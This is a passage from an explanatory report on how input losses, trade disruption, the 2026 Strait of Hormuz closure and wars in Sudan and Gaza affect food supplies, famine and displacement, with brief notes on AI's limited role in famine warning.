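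The main weakness of Moersdorf's model is that it compares different places instead of following the same fields as they lose their inputs. Places that use a lot of fertiliser also tend to have better seed, roads and advice, so the model may overestimate the effect of fertiliser. Oddly, the model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent if farmers used no pesticides, which the researchers think may be due to poor data. The model also overestimates the lowest yields, and the researchers had to discard many grid squares, especially in Africa, because data was missing.

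The real losses could be larger, because the researchers left out seed supply, farmers' skills, tools and the health of draft animals, and they expect that most of the missing factors would increase the losses. Most maize farmers, for example, plant hybrid seed, which they buy every year because saved seed performs poorly. An earlier study, which assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, estimated a loss of 60 per cent. But *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), an earlier thesis that used the same approach, estimated smaller losses of 10 to 30 per cent in the first year and 34 to 43 per cent later.

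People might also do better than the model assumes. It does not include rising prices, which would push farmers to try other crops and methods. Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply* quotes one commentator who points out that farming is not "a command-and-control sector". Engineers would also be trying to restore power. The first year matters most, because tractors could still run while farmers built carts, trained animals and changed their crops. A country that restarted its fuel and fertiliser plants within a year could avoid much of the later loss.

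### How trade spreads a shortage

Trade usually protects people from a bad harvest at home. Moersdorf and colleagues describe the food system as "robust, yet fragile", because it copes well with small shocks but depends on a few big exporters.

A modest fall in an exporting country's harvest can cause a much larger percentage fall in its exports. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, eats 70 million and exports 30 million. If its harvest falls by 20 per cent and it feeds its own people first, its exports fall by two-thirds, to 10 million tonnes.

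Governments sometimes cut exports even without such a loss. India restricted its rice exports to protect supplies at home when it accounted for about a third of world rice trade. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) reports that rice prices then rose by double-digit percentages worldwide and in India. One ban can also lead to others, because governments that doubt they can import food have a reason to keep their own.

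Food prices rise steeply in a shortage because people cut other spending before they cut food. If a 10 per cent price rise made people buy 1 per cent less grain, the price would have to rise by about 50 per cent to cut consumption by 5 per cent. Rich households would barely change what they ate, so poor households would do most of the cutting back.

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used a network model to estimate how lower yields would affect trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice. In the model, countries are points and trade flows are the links between them. They compared a nuclear war that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere with a worldwide loss of infrastructure that had a similar overall effect on yields.

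Most countries lost 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports after the simulated nuclear war, but only 25 to 50 per cent after the simulated loss of infrastructure. The cold that followed the war reduced trade more because it hit the main exporters hardest, while the loss of inputs affected countries more evenly.

The comparison covers only lower yields. Governments would probably also ban exports, which could make both outcomes worse. Without electricity, ports could barely load grain and ships would struggle to refuel, so the loss of infrastructure might disrupt trade more than the model suggests. On the other hand, the model's network is built from existing trade, so it cannot show how well importers would find new suppliers.

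### The Strait of Hormuz since February 2026

The Iran war has shown how a conflict can affect food supplies by blocking an important trade route, but it is not an example of AI causing a food crisis. The nearest thing to a link with AI is Feldstein's untested view that fast targeting made leaders overconfident.

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran declared it closed to "hostile" shipping on 28 February, and the United States later blockaded Iran's ports. The closure has never been complete. The strait handled about 138 vessels a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today* (2026). Between 22 and 25 November, about 32 a day crossed with American help. Attackers had struck 17 tankers since the start of November.

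Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN's task force on fertiliser shipments, estimates that a third of the world's fertiliser passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war (Villalobos and Pollard, *UN official urges Iran, US to let fertilisers through Hormuz Strait*). He presumably meant traded fertiliser, because much of the world's production is used in the country that makes it. *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an estimate by the financial data company S&P Global that disruption at the strait affects 29 per cent of trade in urea. The disruption also affects nearly half of the trade in sulphur, which factories use to make phosphate fertiliser. The Middle East's fertiliser exports had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of October (Rahman, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, 2026).

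The likely worldwide effect is smaller than these figures suggest. Countries trade only about 30 per cent of the urea the world makes. If 29 per cent of that trade relied on the strait and 70 per cent of that share stopped, the world lost about 6 per cent of its urea (0.30 × 0.29 × 0.70). If every farm shared the loss equally, yields would fall by less than 2 per cent, according to the curve above.

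That estimate leaves out the effect of expensive gas on factories elsewhere. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Gaspreis klettert über 90 Euro*, which cites the *Financial Times*, European companies have shut down at least 28 per cent of the continent's ammonia production capacity. They replaced some of the lost output with imports, which in September reached their highest level in four years. European companies could afford to do this, but officials in Nepal told Moreira da Silva that farmers there could no longer afford fertiliser.

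Urea prices reached their highest level since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. In November, Moreira da Silva said that fertiliser prices had risen by 30 per cent since the blockades began. After a rise of that size, a farmer whose budget used to buy 100 kg of nitrogen could buy only 77 kg, and the yield would fall by about 7 per cent on the curve above.

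Fertiliser prices have not risen steadily. In September, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) described "a mixed picture" for prices and supplies worldwide. The price of urea at Baltic ports fell 12 per cent between early October and mid-November, according to Kommersant's *Удобренный спрос*. China had resumed exports after restricting them, and demand was low after the end of the farming season. A lower price can therefore mean that supply has improved, farmers are buying less, or both.

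Energy prices have risen much more than food prices. The table takes its gas and ammonia figures from Berliner Zeitung, its oil figures from Business Today's *Hormuz blockade no bar*, and its farm costs for Uruguay, which imports most of its fertiliser, from Búsqueda's *Ante “vulnerabilidad” por shocks en fertilizantes, Opypa sugiere diversificar* (2026). The food price index comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026).

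| Price or cost | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas in Europe, per megawatt-hour | €32 before the war | Just over €90 in late November | +180% |
| Making a tonne of ammonia in Europe | About $550 | $1,096 | +100% |
| Brent crude oil, per barrel | $73 before the war | $92 in mid-November | +26% |
| Fertiliser for a hectare of wheat in Uruguay | $230 in 2025 | $263 in 2026 | +14% |
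| All costs for a hectare of wheat in Uruguay | $838 in 2025 | $888 in 2026 | +6% |
| World food price index | About 125 in November 2025 | 132 in November 2026 | +5% |

Fertiliser made up only 27 per cent of a Uruguayan wheat farmer's costs before the war, so a sharp rise in its price raises total costs by a smaller percentage. The food index measures international prices, not what people pay in shops. It was still 17.6 per cent below the peak it reached in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

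### Harvests so far

The world's total cereal harvest has not fallen much. In November, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast a 2026 harvest of 2.999 billion tonnes, the second-largest on record after 2025's, according to Fakti.bg's *Global food prices fell by 1.2% in October* (2026). The forecast is not final, but farmers had already harvested many of the year's crops when the FAO made it.

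The good harvest is weak evidence that the world can do without the Gulf's fertiliser. When the war began, some of the crops were already in the ground and many farmers had probably bought their fertiliser. FAO (2026) found that fertiliser was least affordable, compared with crop prices, between April and June. A farmer who used less fertiliser in those months might not have harvested the crop until autumn, or in some places until the following year.

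Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of the strait. FAO forecasts a 2.5 per cent fall in rice production, which it blames on bad weather linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and on low profits for growers. Expensive fertiliser may have contributed to the low profits.

FAO also expects world trade in cereals to shrink by 3.3 per cent in the 2026/27 season. Nearly all of this decline is in wheat, and much of it is linked to another war. Grain shipments from the main Ukrainian and Russian ports on the Black Sea and Sea of Azov fell from 7.8 million tonnes in September 2025 to less than 500,000 tonnes in September 2026, according to Bianet's *Global fertilizer supplies tighten as production costs rise in Turkey* (2026). Unsold wheat is piling up in Russia and Ukraine. A transport shortage like this can raise prices for importers even when the harvest is good.

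The effects could be very different in 2027. FAO expects world production of nitrogen fertiliser to have fallen in 2026, and warns that high costs could lead farmers to use less. S&P Global expects greater risks to food supplies in 2027 if the disruption continues. A strong El Niño could also damage the 2027 harvests. To separate its effects from those of lower fertiliser use, researchers would need to know how much fertiliser farmers used and how much rain fell on their fields.

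The most widely quoted figure for hunger caused by the closure is also a forecast, not a count. Moreira da Silva warned that if farmers kept missing planting seasons, 45 million people might face severe and acute food insecurity and 30 million might fall into poverty.

There are already reports of hardship in individual countries. Sudan's finance minister told Moreira da Silva that food prices there had doubled in six months. But Sudan has had a civil war since 2023, so the strait is unlikely to be the only cause. Moreira da Silva also lists Mozambique, Kenya, Somalia, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka among the countries facing a serious impact.

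### The UN's fertiliser corridor

In August the UN Secretary-General proposed a way to protect fertiliser shipments through the Strait of Hormuz (Massoud, 2026, *UN chief proposes mechanism to protect fertiliser flow through Strait of Hormuz*). Iran and the United States would both have to agree to it. In mid-October an official overseeing the plan warned that parts of Asia and Africa could face a food crisis unless a deal was reached within weeks (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*).

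On 14 November Moreira da Silva was still asking both governments to let the ships through. He said the UN could get shipments moving within 7 to 10 days and needed only five fertiliser vessels a day. That is less than a sixth of the number that crossed with American help later that month, so the strait has room for them. But the UN plan depends on Iran's consent, and the ships that crossed with American help sailed without it and at risk of attack.

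IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that the strait was still severely restricted at the beginning of December. According to Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours*, Iran had offered to ease the restrictions within 48 hours if the United States lifted its blockade and met other demands, including compensation and an end to sanctions. Moreira da Silva wants the two governments to let fertiliser through before they settle their larger disputes, because farmers cannot postpone planting until the talks end.

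## When a food shortage becomes a famine

A country can lose much of its harvest without a famine if it has stocks, can afford imports and gets food to the people who need it. Famine can also strike a country that has enough food. To judge how many people a shortage might kill, we need to know how much food there is, who controls it and who can still get it.

### Why people starve where there is food

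The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starve when they can no longer obtain food, even if there is plenty nearby. People can grow food, buy it, work for it, or receive it from relatives or the state. Sen used the word "entitlement" for everything a person can lawfully obtain in these ways.

Suppose a farm labourer earns $2 a day and spends it all on rice at $0.50 a kilogram, which buys 4 kg. If the price doubles and there is only half as much work, the labourer earns an average of $1 a day, which buys 1 kg. The family has lost three-quarters of its food, even if the harvest was normal.

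Sen's best-known example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about 3 million people. He calculated that Bengal's food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what many rural labourers could pay. Critics such as the economist Peter Bowbrick reply that the harvest figures were unreliable and the real shortage was much larger. The Bangladesh famine of 1974 may be a better example. Floods left farm labourers without work, and people starved in a year with more food per person than in the years just before and after.

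Sen's theory works better for a family that cannot afford rice than for one trapped in a besieged village, and he acknowledged that it does not cover looting well. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), Alex de Waal, who directs the World Peace Foundation, treats starvation as something people do to other people, for example by besieging a town, burning crops or blocking aid. He also blames leaders who keep a policy after learning that it is starving people. If he is right, sending more food may not end a famine, because the people who caused it may also control the roads needed to deliver the food.

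### How the IPC defines famine

Aid agencies and governments use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which sorts areas into five phases. Phase 3 is "crisis", Phase 4 "emergency" and Phase 5 famine. According to the fact sheet IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it meets three conditions:

- At least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
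- At least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The death threshold for children is 4 per 10,000 a day, according to UN News' *What is famine?* The general threshold of 2 per 10,000 means 20 deaths a day in a town of 100,000, or about 600 a month.

Health workers normally judge malnutrition by a child's weight for its height. Where they cannot do a full survey, they can measure the upper arm with a tape. This tends to identify fewer malnourished children, so analysts use a threshold of 15 per cent and look for other evidence that conditions have reached Phase 5.

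Analysts can also classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence for two of the three conditions and good reason to think the area has met the third. Households can be in Phase 5 ("catastrophe") even if their area is not in famine. A "risk of famine" warning means that famine has a realistic chance of happening but is not the most likely outcome.

### The famines in Sudan

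Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The IPC's expert committee found famine in a camp near the city of El Fasher in July 2024. In November 2025, IPC (2025) reported famine in El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, a town in South Kordofan.

Both places had been under siege for months. A siege can turn hunger into famine in several steps:

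1. Fighters close the roads, so traders cannot restock and prices rise.
2. Farmers cannot reach their fields, labourers lose their jobs, and families sell what they own.
3. Aid convoys cannot get in.
4. Malnourished people catch diseases that they would normally survive.

The American famine-warning service FEWS NET (2025) described a similar sequence in its scenario for how the war could cause famine. Sen's theory explains the lost wages and high prices, and de Waal's explains the closed roads.

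El Fasher fell to the RSF on 26 October 2025, and many of its people fled to remote districts near Chad. A December survey in one of these districts, Um Baru, found that 52.9 per cent of young children were acutely malnourished, according to UN News' *Sudan* (2026). In neighbouring Kernoi the figure was about 34 per cent. The IPC issued an alert but did not formally classify either district as in famine. The army broke the siege of Kadugli in early February 2026, according to Africanews' *Experts warn famine conditions spreading in Sudan's Darfur region* (2026).

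Food Security Cluster's *Sudan* reported 21.2 million people in Phase 3 or worse in September 2025, including 375,000 in Phase 5. By May 2026 the totals had fallen to 19.5 million and 135,000, according to IPC's *Sudan* (2026), with 14 areas still at risk of famine. Part of the fall may be seasonal, because hunger in Sudan peaks in September, shortly before the harvest.

The situation has since worsened. UN News' *Sudan* reports that, according to an IPC alert of 12 October, drought covered more than half the country and rain came too late for most cereal crops. In two camps in South Darfur, 38 and 30.8 per cent of children were acutely malnourished. The expert committee lacked the survey data for a full analysis, so it could not say how many places were in famine. In late November the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, still considered famine a major concern.

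Aid has also been underfunded. The United States supplied nearly 44 per cent of Sudan's aid in 2024. When US funding stopped, about 80 per cent of Sudan's community kitchens had to close, according to Zeteo's *Famine Conditions Spread in Sudan Amid World’s Worst Hunger Crisis*. By October 2026 donors had provided less than half of what the UN had asked for that year.

A Sudanese civilian coalition, quoted in Pan-African News Wire's *Famine in Sudan is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026), blames the famine on the continuing war rather than nature, though it also lists extreme weather and shortages of farm supplies among the causes. A drought on this scale would be dangerous even in peacetime, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has made fertiliser harder to afford. But without the war, food could reach the affected areas far more easily.

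### The famine in Gaza

No food entered Gaza between 2 March and 19 May 2025, while Israel was blocking supplies, and too little came in over the following months. In August the IPC's expert committee found famine, "with reasonable evidence", in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. IPC's *Famine Review Committee* (2025) gives the evidence:

- **Farming:** only 1.5 per cent of cropland was both undamaged and accessible.
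- **Aid:** agencies had enough food on the way to feed all of Gaza for at least three months, but much of it was waiting just outside. Hungry people or armed groups took much of what UN trucks did bring in.
- **Income:** nearly 80 per cent of households had no income. Fees could take up to half of any money that relatives sent electronically.

The committee cited an estimate that Gaza had enough food to give each person about 1,394 kilocalories a day if it were shared equally, which is about two-thirds of the minimum people need. Gaza as a whole was therefore short of food, but the shortage was local, since there was more food a few kilometres away.

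The weakest evidence was for the number of deaths. By 15 August, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition or starvation, with a recent average of six a day. For all 2.1 million people in Gaza, the IPC's threshold would be 420 deaths a day. The famine finding covered only one governorate, so the relevant number is smaller, but still far above six. The committee argued that the ministry missed deaths at home and deaths in which malnutrition made an injury or illness fatal. This is plausible because few hospitals were working, but nobody has been able to count the missed deaths.

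Israel rejected the finding. Responding to claims that the IPC had lowered its standards for Gaza, de Waal told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that measuring children's arms was standard practice. He also said Israel was preventing the surveys that would have produced better data.

A famine caused by blocked supplies can end quickly if food is available elsewhere and is allowed in. More food entered Gaza after Israel and Hamas agreed a ceasefire in October 2025, and in December the IPC found that Gaza City was no longer in famine. More than 100,000 people were still in Phase 5 in October and November, but TRT World's *Gaza famine risk eases briefly, nearly 2M still face hunger crisis* reports that the IPC expected that number to fall to about 1,900 over the following months.

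By July 2026 the IPC classified all five of Gaza's governorates as Phase 3 (The Korea Times, *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile*, 2026). Acute malnutrition had fallen to a level the IPC considers acceptable. But in the spring about 59 per cent of Gaza's people were still in Phase 3 or worse, and the IPC expected this to rise to 67 per cent by December (Le Poidevin, *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements*, 2026). Israel's foreign ministry said the country does not restrict food and had let in more than 1.8 million tons since the ceasefire.

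Bakeries in Gaza were closing in October because less flour was crossing the border, according to the head of a bakers' association quoted in *Famine warnings return to Gaza* (deHahn, 2026). At the end of November the UN expected 67 per cent of people to remain in a food crisis, and *La ONU alerta* (Elia, 2026) names aid cuts and winter as the main threats. Gaza has not returned to famine, but most of its people rely on aid that could stop again.

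There is no evidence that AI caused the famine in Sudan or Gaza. Israel has used AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza, but governments can close border crossings without AI.

### When the whole world runs short

Sen and de Waal mostly wrote about famines that outside food could have relieved. Outside food could not relieve a famine after a nuclear war large enough to ruin harvests everywhere. If the world has less food than people need, some will go hungry even if everybody shares perfectly and no army blocks deliveries.

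Sen's and de Waal's accounts would still help to explain who starved. Rich people could outbid poor ones for food, and governments could seize grain for their soldiers or supporters. In a mild worldwide shortage, the way food was distributed could determine whether there was a famine. In a severe one, it could change the number of deaths but not prevent them all, unless people found other things to eat.

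In a simplified example, a country has 10 million people who each need 2,100 kilocalories a day, and its food supply falls from 3,000 to 1,800 kilocalories per person per day.

1. Before the shortage, the country has 30 billion kilocalories a day, enough for 14.3 million people.
2. Afterwards it has 18 billion.
3. If the government gives out full rations of 2,100, it can feed 8.6 million people (18 billion ÷ 2,100). The other 1.4 million get nothing.
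4. If 2 million people keep eating 3,000 each, they use 6 billion. The remaining 12 billion provides full rations for 5.7 million people, so 2.3 million get nothing.

In this example, letting a fifth of the population eat as before leaves almost 900,000 more people without food.

The figures of 1.4 million and 2.3 million both assume that everyone gets either a full ration or nothing. Real shortages leave many people with something in between, so neither figure is a forecast of deaths. If the country shared its food equally, each person would get 1,800 kilocalories a day. Many healthy adults would lose weight but could live on that for a long time. Some people who were already ill or frail might die.

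The result also depends heavily on the size of the ration. Xia and colleagues used a ration of 1,911 kilocalories to estimate deaths after a nuclear war. With that ration, the same 18 billion kilocalories would leave about 580,000 people without food instead of 1.4 million.

The example also leaves out time, disease and people's reactions. A shortage that lasts three weeks kills far fewer people than one that lasts two years. Some people would find wild food, leave the country or receive aid. But epidemics or fighting over food could kill people who had enough to eat.

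IPC figures describe people's condition at a particular time, not how many have died. For the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, World Peace Foundation (2024) lists 353,000 people in Phase 5 in July 2021 and an estimated 336,000 deaths between 2020 and 2022. The similarity is misleading because the second number covers about two years. For most of the recent crises on its list, including Gaza and Sudan, the foundation gives the number of deaths as "not known".

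### Feeding people without normal harvests

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) examines what people could eat after a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The timings in the table are based on this paper, but the difficulties are mostly practical ones that any such plan would face.

| Source of food | When it could help | Main difficulty |
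|---|---|---|
| Existing stocks | At once, for about 3 to 6 months | They run out long before harvests recover |
| Grain meant for animals | At once | Farmers have to slaughter many animals early |
| Potatoes, sugar beet and other hardy crops | From the next suitable planting | Farmers need the right seed in the right place |
| Seaweed | After about 6 months | Production has to grow enormously |
| Sugar made from wood and straw | After about 6 months | Companies have to convert factories |
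| Crops in simple greenhouses | After 6 to 12 months | Builders need a lot of material |
| Protein from bacteria fed on methane or hydrogen | After about a year | The new plants need gas and electricity |

Feeding grain to people instead of animals could help a great deal, because animals typically return only 3 to 17 per cent of the calories they eat. Slaughtering pigs and chickens early would also provide meat for a few months. Cattle can live on grass and straw, which people cannot eat, and they produce about six times as many calories from it in milk as in meat. A country might therefore want to keep its dairy cows.

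Seaweed grows in weak light and needs no farmland, but people harvest very little of it today. Pham and colleagues cite a 2012 harvest of 3 million dry tonnes. If a gram contains about 2.5 kilocalories, that harvest would supply about 0.1 per cent of the calories 8 billion people need in a year. Seaweed could become a useful part of people's diet only if farms grew many times more of it and ports, boats and rope factories kept working.

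Pham and colleagues concluded that people could get most of the nutrients they need from these foods, though they might not get enough vitamins D, E and K. The team assumed "an effective response", in which governments and companies prepared in advance and expanded production quickly. They did not test whether poor people could obtain the food, which is Sen's central concern. Most of the team worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that promotes such preparations, so they may be too optimistic about how well people would respond in a crisis.

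In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2024), Rivers, Hinge and colleagues modelled the effects of the same amount of soot country by country. They compared a world that carries on much as before with one that rations its stocks, diverts animal feed, moves crops and produces substitute foods. They found that adaptation and continued trade could greatly reduce the famine. This is much more hopeful than Xia's no-trade estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, but it depends on governments cooperating after a nuclear war.

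#### New Zealand's frost-resistant crops

New Zealand researchers Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) looked for the combination of hardy crops that could feed a country's whole population from the least land. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, they assumed that all the country's foreign trade would stop.

For each crop *i*, let *a* be the area planted, *y* the yield, and *e* and *p* the energy and protein in a tonne of it. The problem is to minimise the total area, Σ*aᵢ*, while meeting two conditions:

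Σ*aᵢyᵢeᵢ* ≥ energy needed by the population

Σ*aᵢyᵢpᵢ* ≥ protein needed by the population

The researchers assumed that people need what the average New Zealander eats now, about 2,080 kilocalories and 81 grams of protein a day. The best crop mix was 97 per cent wheat and 3 per cent carrots. With normal yields, growing this would take 116,000 hectares, or 19 per cent of the country's cropland. In the worst nuclear winter they considered, yields fall by 61 per cent, so the area needed rises to 116,000 ÷ 0.39, or about 297,000 hectares, which is still less than half the cropland.

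However, New Zealand's current harvest of frost-resistant crops would cover only about 74 per cent of people's energy needs in normal weather, and 29 per cent in the worst case. If people got half of their food from other sources, such as grass-fed animals and greenhouses, these crops would cover the rest in every scenario except the worst.

The calculation assumes a lot of cooperation within New Zealand, though it doesn't rely on help from abroad. Farmers would have to switch to wheat in time, and someone would have to make sure that everyone got a share. It also assumes that farmers could still get enough fuel, fertiliser and seed, much of which New Zealand imports. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the government might have to ration fuel and ban feeding edible crops to animals.

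New Zealand's food exports contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat, although much of this is dairy, which depends on imported fuel and large factories. Trading food for Australian fuel could help both countries, as long as ships could still sail and each government trusted the other to deliver.

### AI and famine warnings

AI can help with famine warnings by finding signs of trouble before survey teams do. In *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger used machine learning to search 11.2 million news articles for signs of a coming food crisis, such as reports of conflict or rising prices. Using these signs substantially improved predictions up to 12 months ahead, in tests on districts in 21 countries between 2009 and 2020. WFP also uses machine learning in its online hunger map to estimate how many people are short of food in places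 without recent surveys.

These systems work less well where wars are most severe. They are trained on past surveys, and checking a new estimate requires measuring children and counting deaths. The IPC's analysts could not classify the besieged Sudanese town of Dilling in 2025 because they lacked data, although they thought conditions there resembled those in Kadugli. An AI model could produce an estimate for Dilling, but it would be hard to check. A model trained on regional food crises might also perform badly in a worldwide shortage, because its training data would contain no examples of one.

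Earlier warnings save lives only if somebody acts on them. FEWS NET began warning about Somalia in 2010, but donors gave most of their money after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died, roughly half of them before the declaration. When drought returned in 2017, donors responded sooner and Somalia avoided famine. But such successes are hard to prove, because when a predicted famine does not happen, the prediction may have been wrong.

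The IPC issued four warnings about Gaza from November 2023 before the famine finding of August 2025, according to WFP's *Famine grips Gaza*. An AI system that predicted the famine a few months earlier would probably have made little difference, because governments already knew of the danger and disagreed about what to do. Governments can also stop warnings by withholding funding. The famine warning system FEWS NET went offline for several months in 2025 after the United States froze the aid money that paid for it.

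AI is likely to save more lives in a drought or a sudden rise in prices, if the government wants to help but doesn't know whom to help first. In 2020 Togo used machine learning on mobile phone records to choose poor people for emergency cash payments. This missed fewer of the poorest people than choosing by district alone would have. Such payments address the problem that Sen described, but they need working phone networks and shops that still have food to sell.

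## Flight, emptied cities and population decline

War, hunger and failed services can empty a city without killing most of its people. The inhabitants may be living with relatives a few hours away and planning to go home, so an empty city does not necessarily mean that society has collapsed. The effect on the country depends on how many of them survive, where they go and whether they return.

### Why people leave, and why many cannot

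Violence makes people leave fastest. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, a research body in Geneva, compiles worldwide figures on people who flee within their own countries. Its *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* records almost 500,000 movements out of Sudan's Zamzam camp after the Rapid Support Forces destroyed it in April 2025. The people in the camp had already fled from somewhere else.

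Other causes drive people out more slowly. A family can live without electric light for months but not without water, and a dialysis patient has to move within days of losing the clinic. Families also leave when their wages stop or their crops fail. allAfrica's *Number of Displaced People Rose in Seven Sudan States in October* (2026) gives figures from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. Nine incidents forced people to flee that month, seven involving fighting and two involving fires. IOM also found more people moving within Darfur because of water shortages, crop failures and lack of work. These causes overlap, since shelling that closes a market also ends the porters' wages.

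Hunger does not always lead to a mass exodus. Sally Findley (1994), in *Does Drought Increase Migration?*, studied families in rural Mali during the drought of 1983–85 and found that migration as a whole did not rise. More women and children left, and more people made short trips to find work or food, but long journeys became harder because families needed the money for food. More than a million people emigrated during the Irish famine of the 1840s, but there too, most of the very poorest could not pay for the passage.

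Many people are too old or ill to travel, and others stay to guard a house or look after someone. Besieging armies close the roads, as they did around El Fasher. Governments close borders, and Ukraine has barred most men of fighting age from leaving. In a long blackout, petrol stations would stop working just as people wanted to drive away. Counts of displaced people leave out everyone who is stuck, though those people may be in more danger than the ones who got out.

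Most people who do flee stay close to home. According to *Global Trends* (2026), the annual report of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), 58 per cent of forcibly displaced people are still in their own country, and 65 per cent of refugees are in a neighbouring country. A short journey costs less, and people who stay nearby are more likely to speak the language and can more easily find relatives and check on their property.

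An IOM household survey in Sudan, published on ReliefWeb, found that 67 per cent of displaced households intended to stay where they were for the next six months. Of those that intended to move, 53 per cent wanted to go home and only 10 per cent wanted to leave Sudan. At most about 3 per cent of all displaced households were therefore planning to go abroad (0.33 × 0.10). Some of the others might have wanted to leave but lacked the means.

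### How many people have fled

The number of people who had fled conflict, violence or persecution fell in 2025 for the first time in a decade, from 123.2 million to 117.8 million, according to UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026). The total was the same in April 2026. UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends* has newer figures for each group but no new overall total.

| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure |
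|---|---|---|
| Forcibly displaced people (UNHCR) | Refugees, asylum-seekers, internally displaced people and others who need international protection | 117.8 million, end of 2025 |
| Refugees (UNHCR) | People who have fled abroad, including 6 million Palestinian refugees and others who need protection | 41.7 million, June 2026 |
| Asylum-seekers (UNHCR) | People waiting for a decision on their claim | 8.6 million, June 2026 |
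| Internally displaced people (UNHCR) | People who have fled conflict or violence within their country | 69.4 million, June 2026 |
| Internally displaced people (IDMC) | The same, plus people who have fled disasters | 82.2 million, end of 2025 |
| Internal displacements (IDMC) | Every forced movement within a country during the year | 62.2 million, 2025 |

The UNHCR and IDMC totals overlap, so adding them would count tens of millions of people twice. The figure for internal displacement in a UNHCR press release comes from IDMC.

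IDMC's figure for movements can be misleading too, because it counts a person who flees three times as three movements and leaves out a refugee who has spent ten years in a camp. IDMC recorded 32.3 million movements caused by conflict in 2025, the most ever, although fewer people were living in displacement at the end of the year than at the start. Almost a third of these movements were temporary evacuations from Tehran during the war with Israel that June, and most of the people who left could go home within weeks.

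Part of the recent fall in recorded displacement may reflect worse counting. IDMC found that 73 per cent of the countries with people displaced by conflict had incomplete or outdated figures. The latest assessment in Afghanistan dated from July 2023. In 2025, IOM made no assessments in 11 of the 26 countries where it had worked the year before, partly because donors had cut funding.

These statistics would also be a poor guide to flight from a worldwide food shortage. UNHCR's total covers people displaced by conflict, violence and persecution. IDMC counts people who flee drought (529,000 movements in 2025), but only if they stay in their own country. A farmer who crosses a border because the harvest failed may not appear in either total.

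The Iran war has added to displacement in 2026. WTOP News' *Nearly 118 million people were displaced by conflict and persecution last year* (2026) reports that 3.2 million people had fled within Iran by March and 1 million within Lebanon by mid-May. Nobody has shown that AI targeting increased the number who fled.

About one person in 70 worldwide is now forcibly displaced. In Xia's 47 Tg case, a severe nuclear winter, 2.5 billion people would be without food, about 21 times as many as are displaced today. Most of the neighbouring countries they might flee to would also be short of food.

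### What happens where people arrive

In mid-2025, one in eight people in Lebanon and one in 15 in Chad were refugees, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends* (2025). Arrivals on that scale push up rents, lengthen queues at wells and clinics, and increase competition for casual work. Landlords and shopkeepers may gain while poor tenants and labourers lose.

Private households support many displaced people. In Sudan, 37 per cent of displaced people live with host families, compared with 20 per cent in formal camps. A family that takes in as many guests as it has members must double its food supply or halve its portions.

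Disease can follow displacement. Irfan and Shah (2025), in *Opposing Forced Displacement and Nuclear War is a Professional Obligation*, point to crowding, missed vaccinations and interrupted treatment. Their editorial contains no new data, but there is a current example in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where health workers had reported Ebola in 69 settlements for displaced people in Ituri province by August 2026.

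Aid can relieve much of this strain, but it is shrinking. UNHCR asked for $8.5 billion for 2026 and had raised $2.9 billion when it published its 2027 appeal, according to The Times of Israel's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* (2026). The agency lowered its request for 2027 because it expects less money, not because fewer people need help.

Researchers disagree about whether refugees also make war more likely. In *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War*, Idean Salehyan and Kristian Gleditsch (2006) compared countries over about half a century and found that those with refugees from a neighbouring state were more likely to have a civil war of their own. But weapons, rebels and economic damage cross the same borders, and a comparison of whole countries can't easily separate their effects from those of refugees.

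*Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict* (Yang-Yang Zhou and Andrew Shaver, 2021) used more detailed data on where refugees lived within each country. It found no evidence that hosting them made new conflict more likely or existing conflict longer or deadlier. In some places the risk of violence fell, possibly because the local economy had grown. This study is the better test of whether refugees cause fighting where they settle, but it would be less likely to detect a war they helped start elsewhere in the country.

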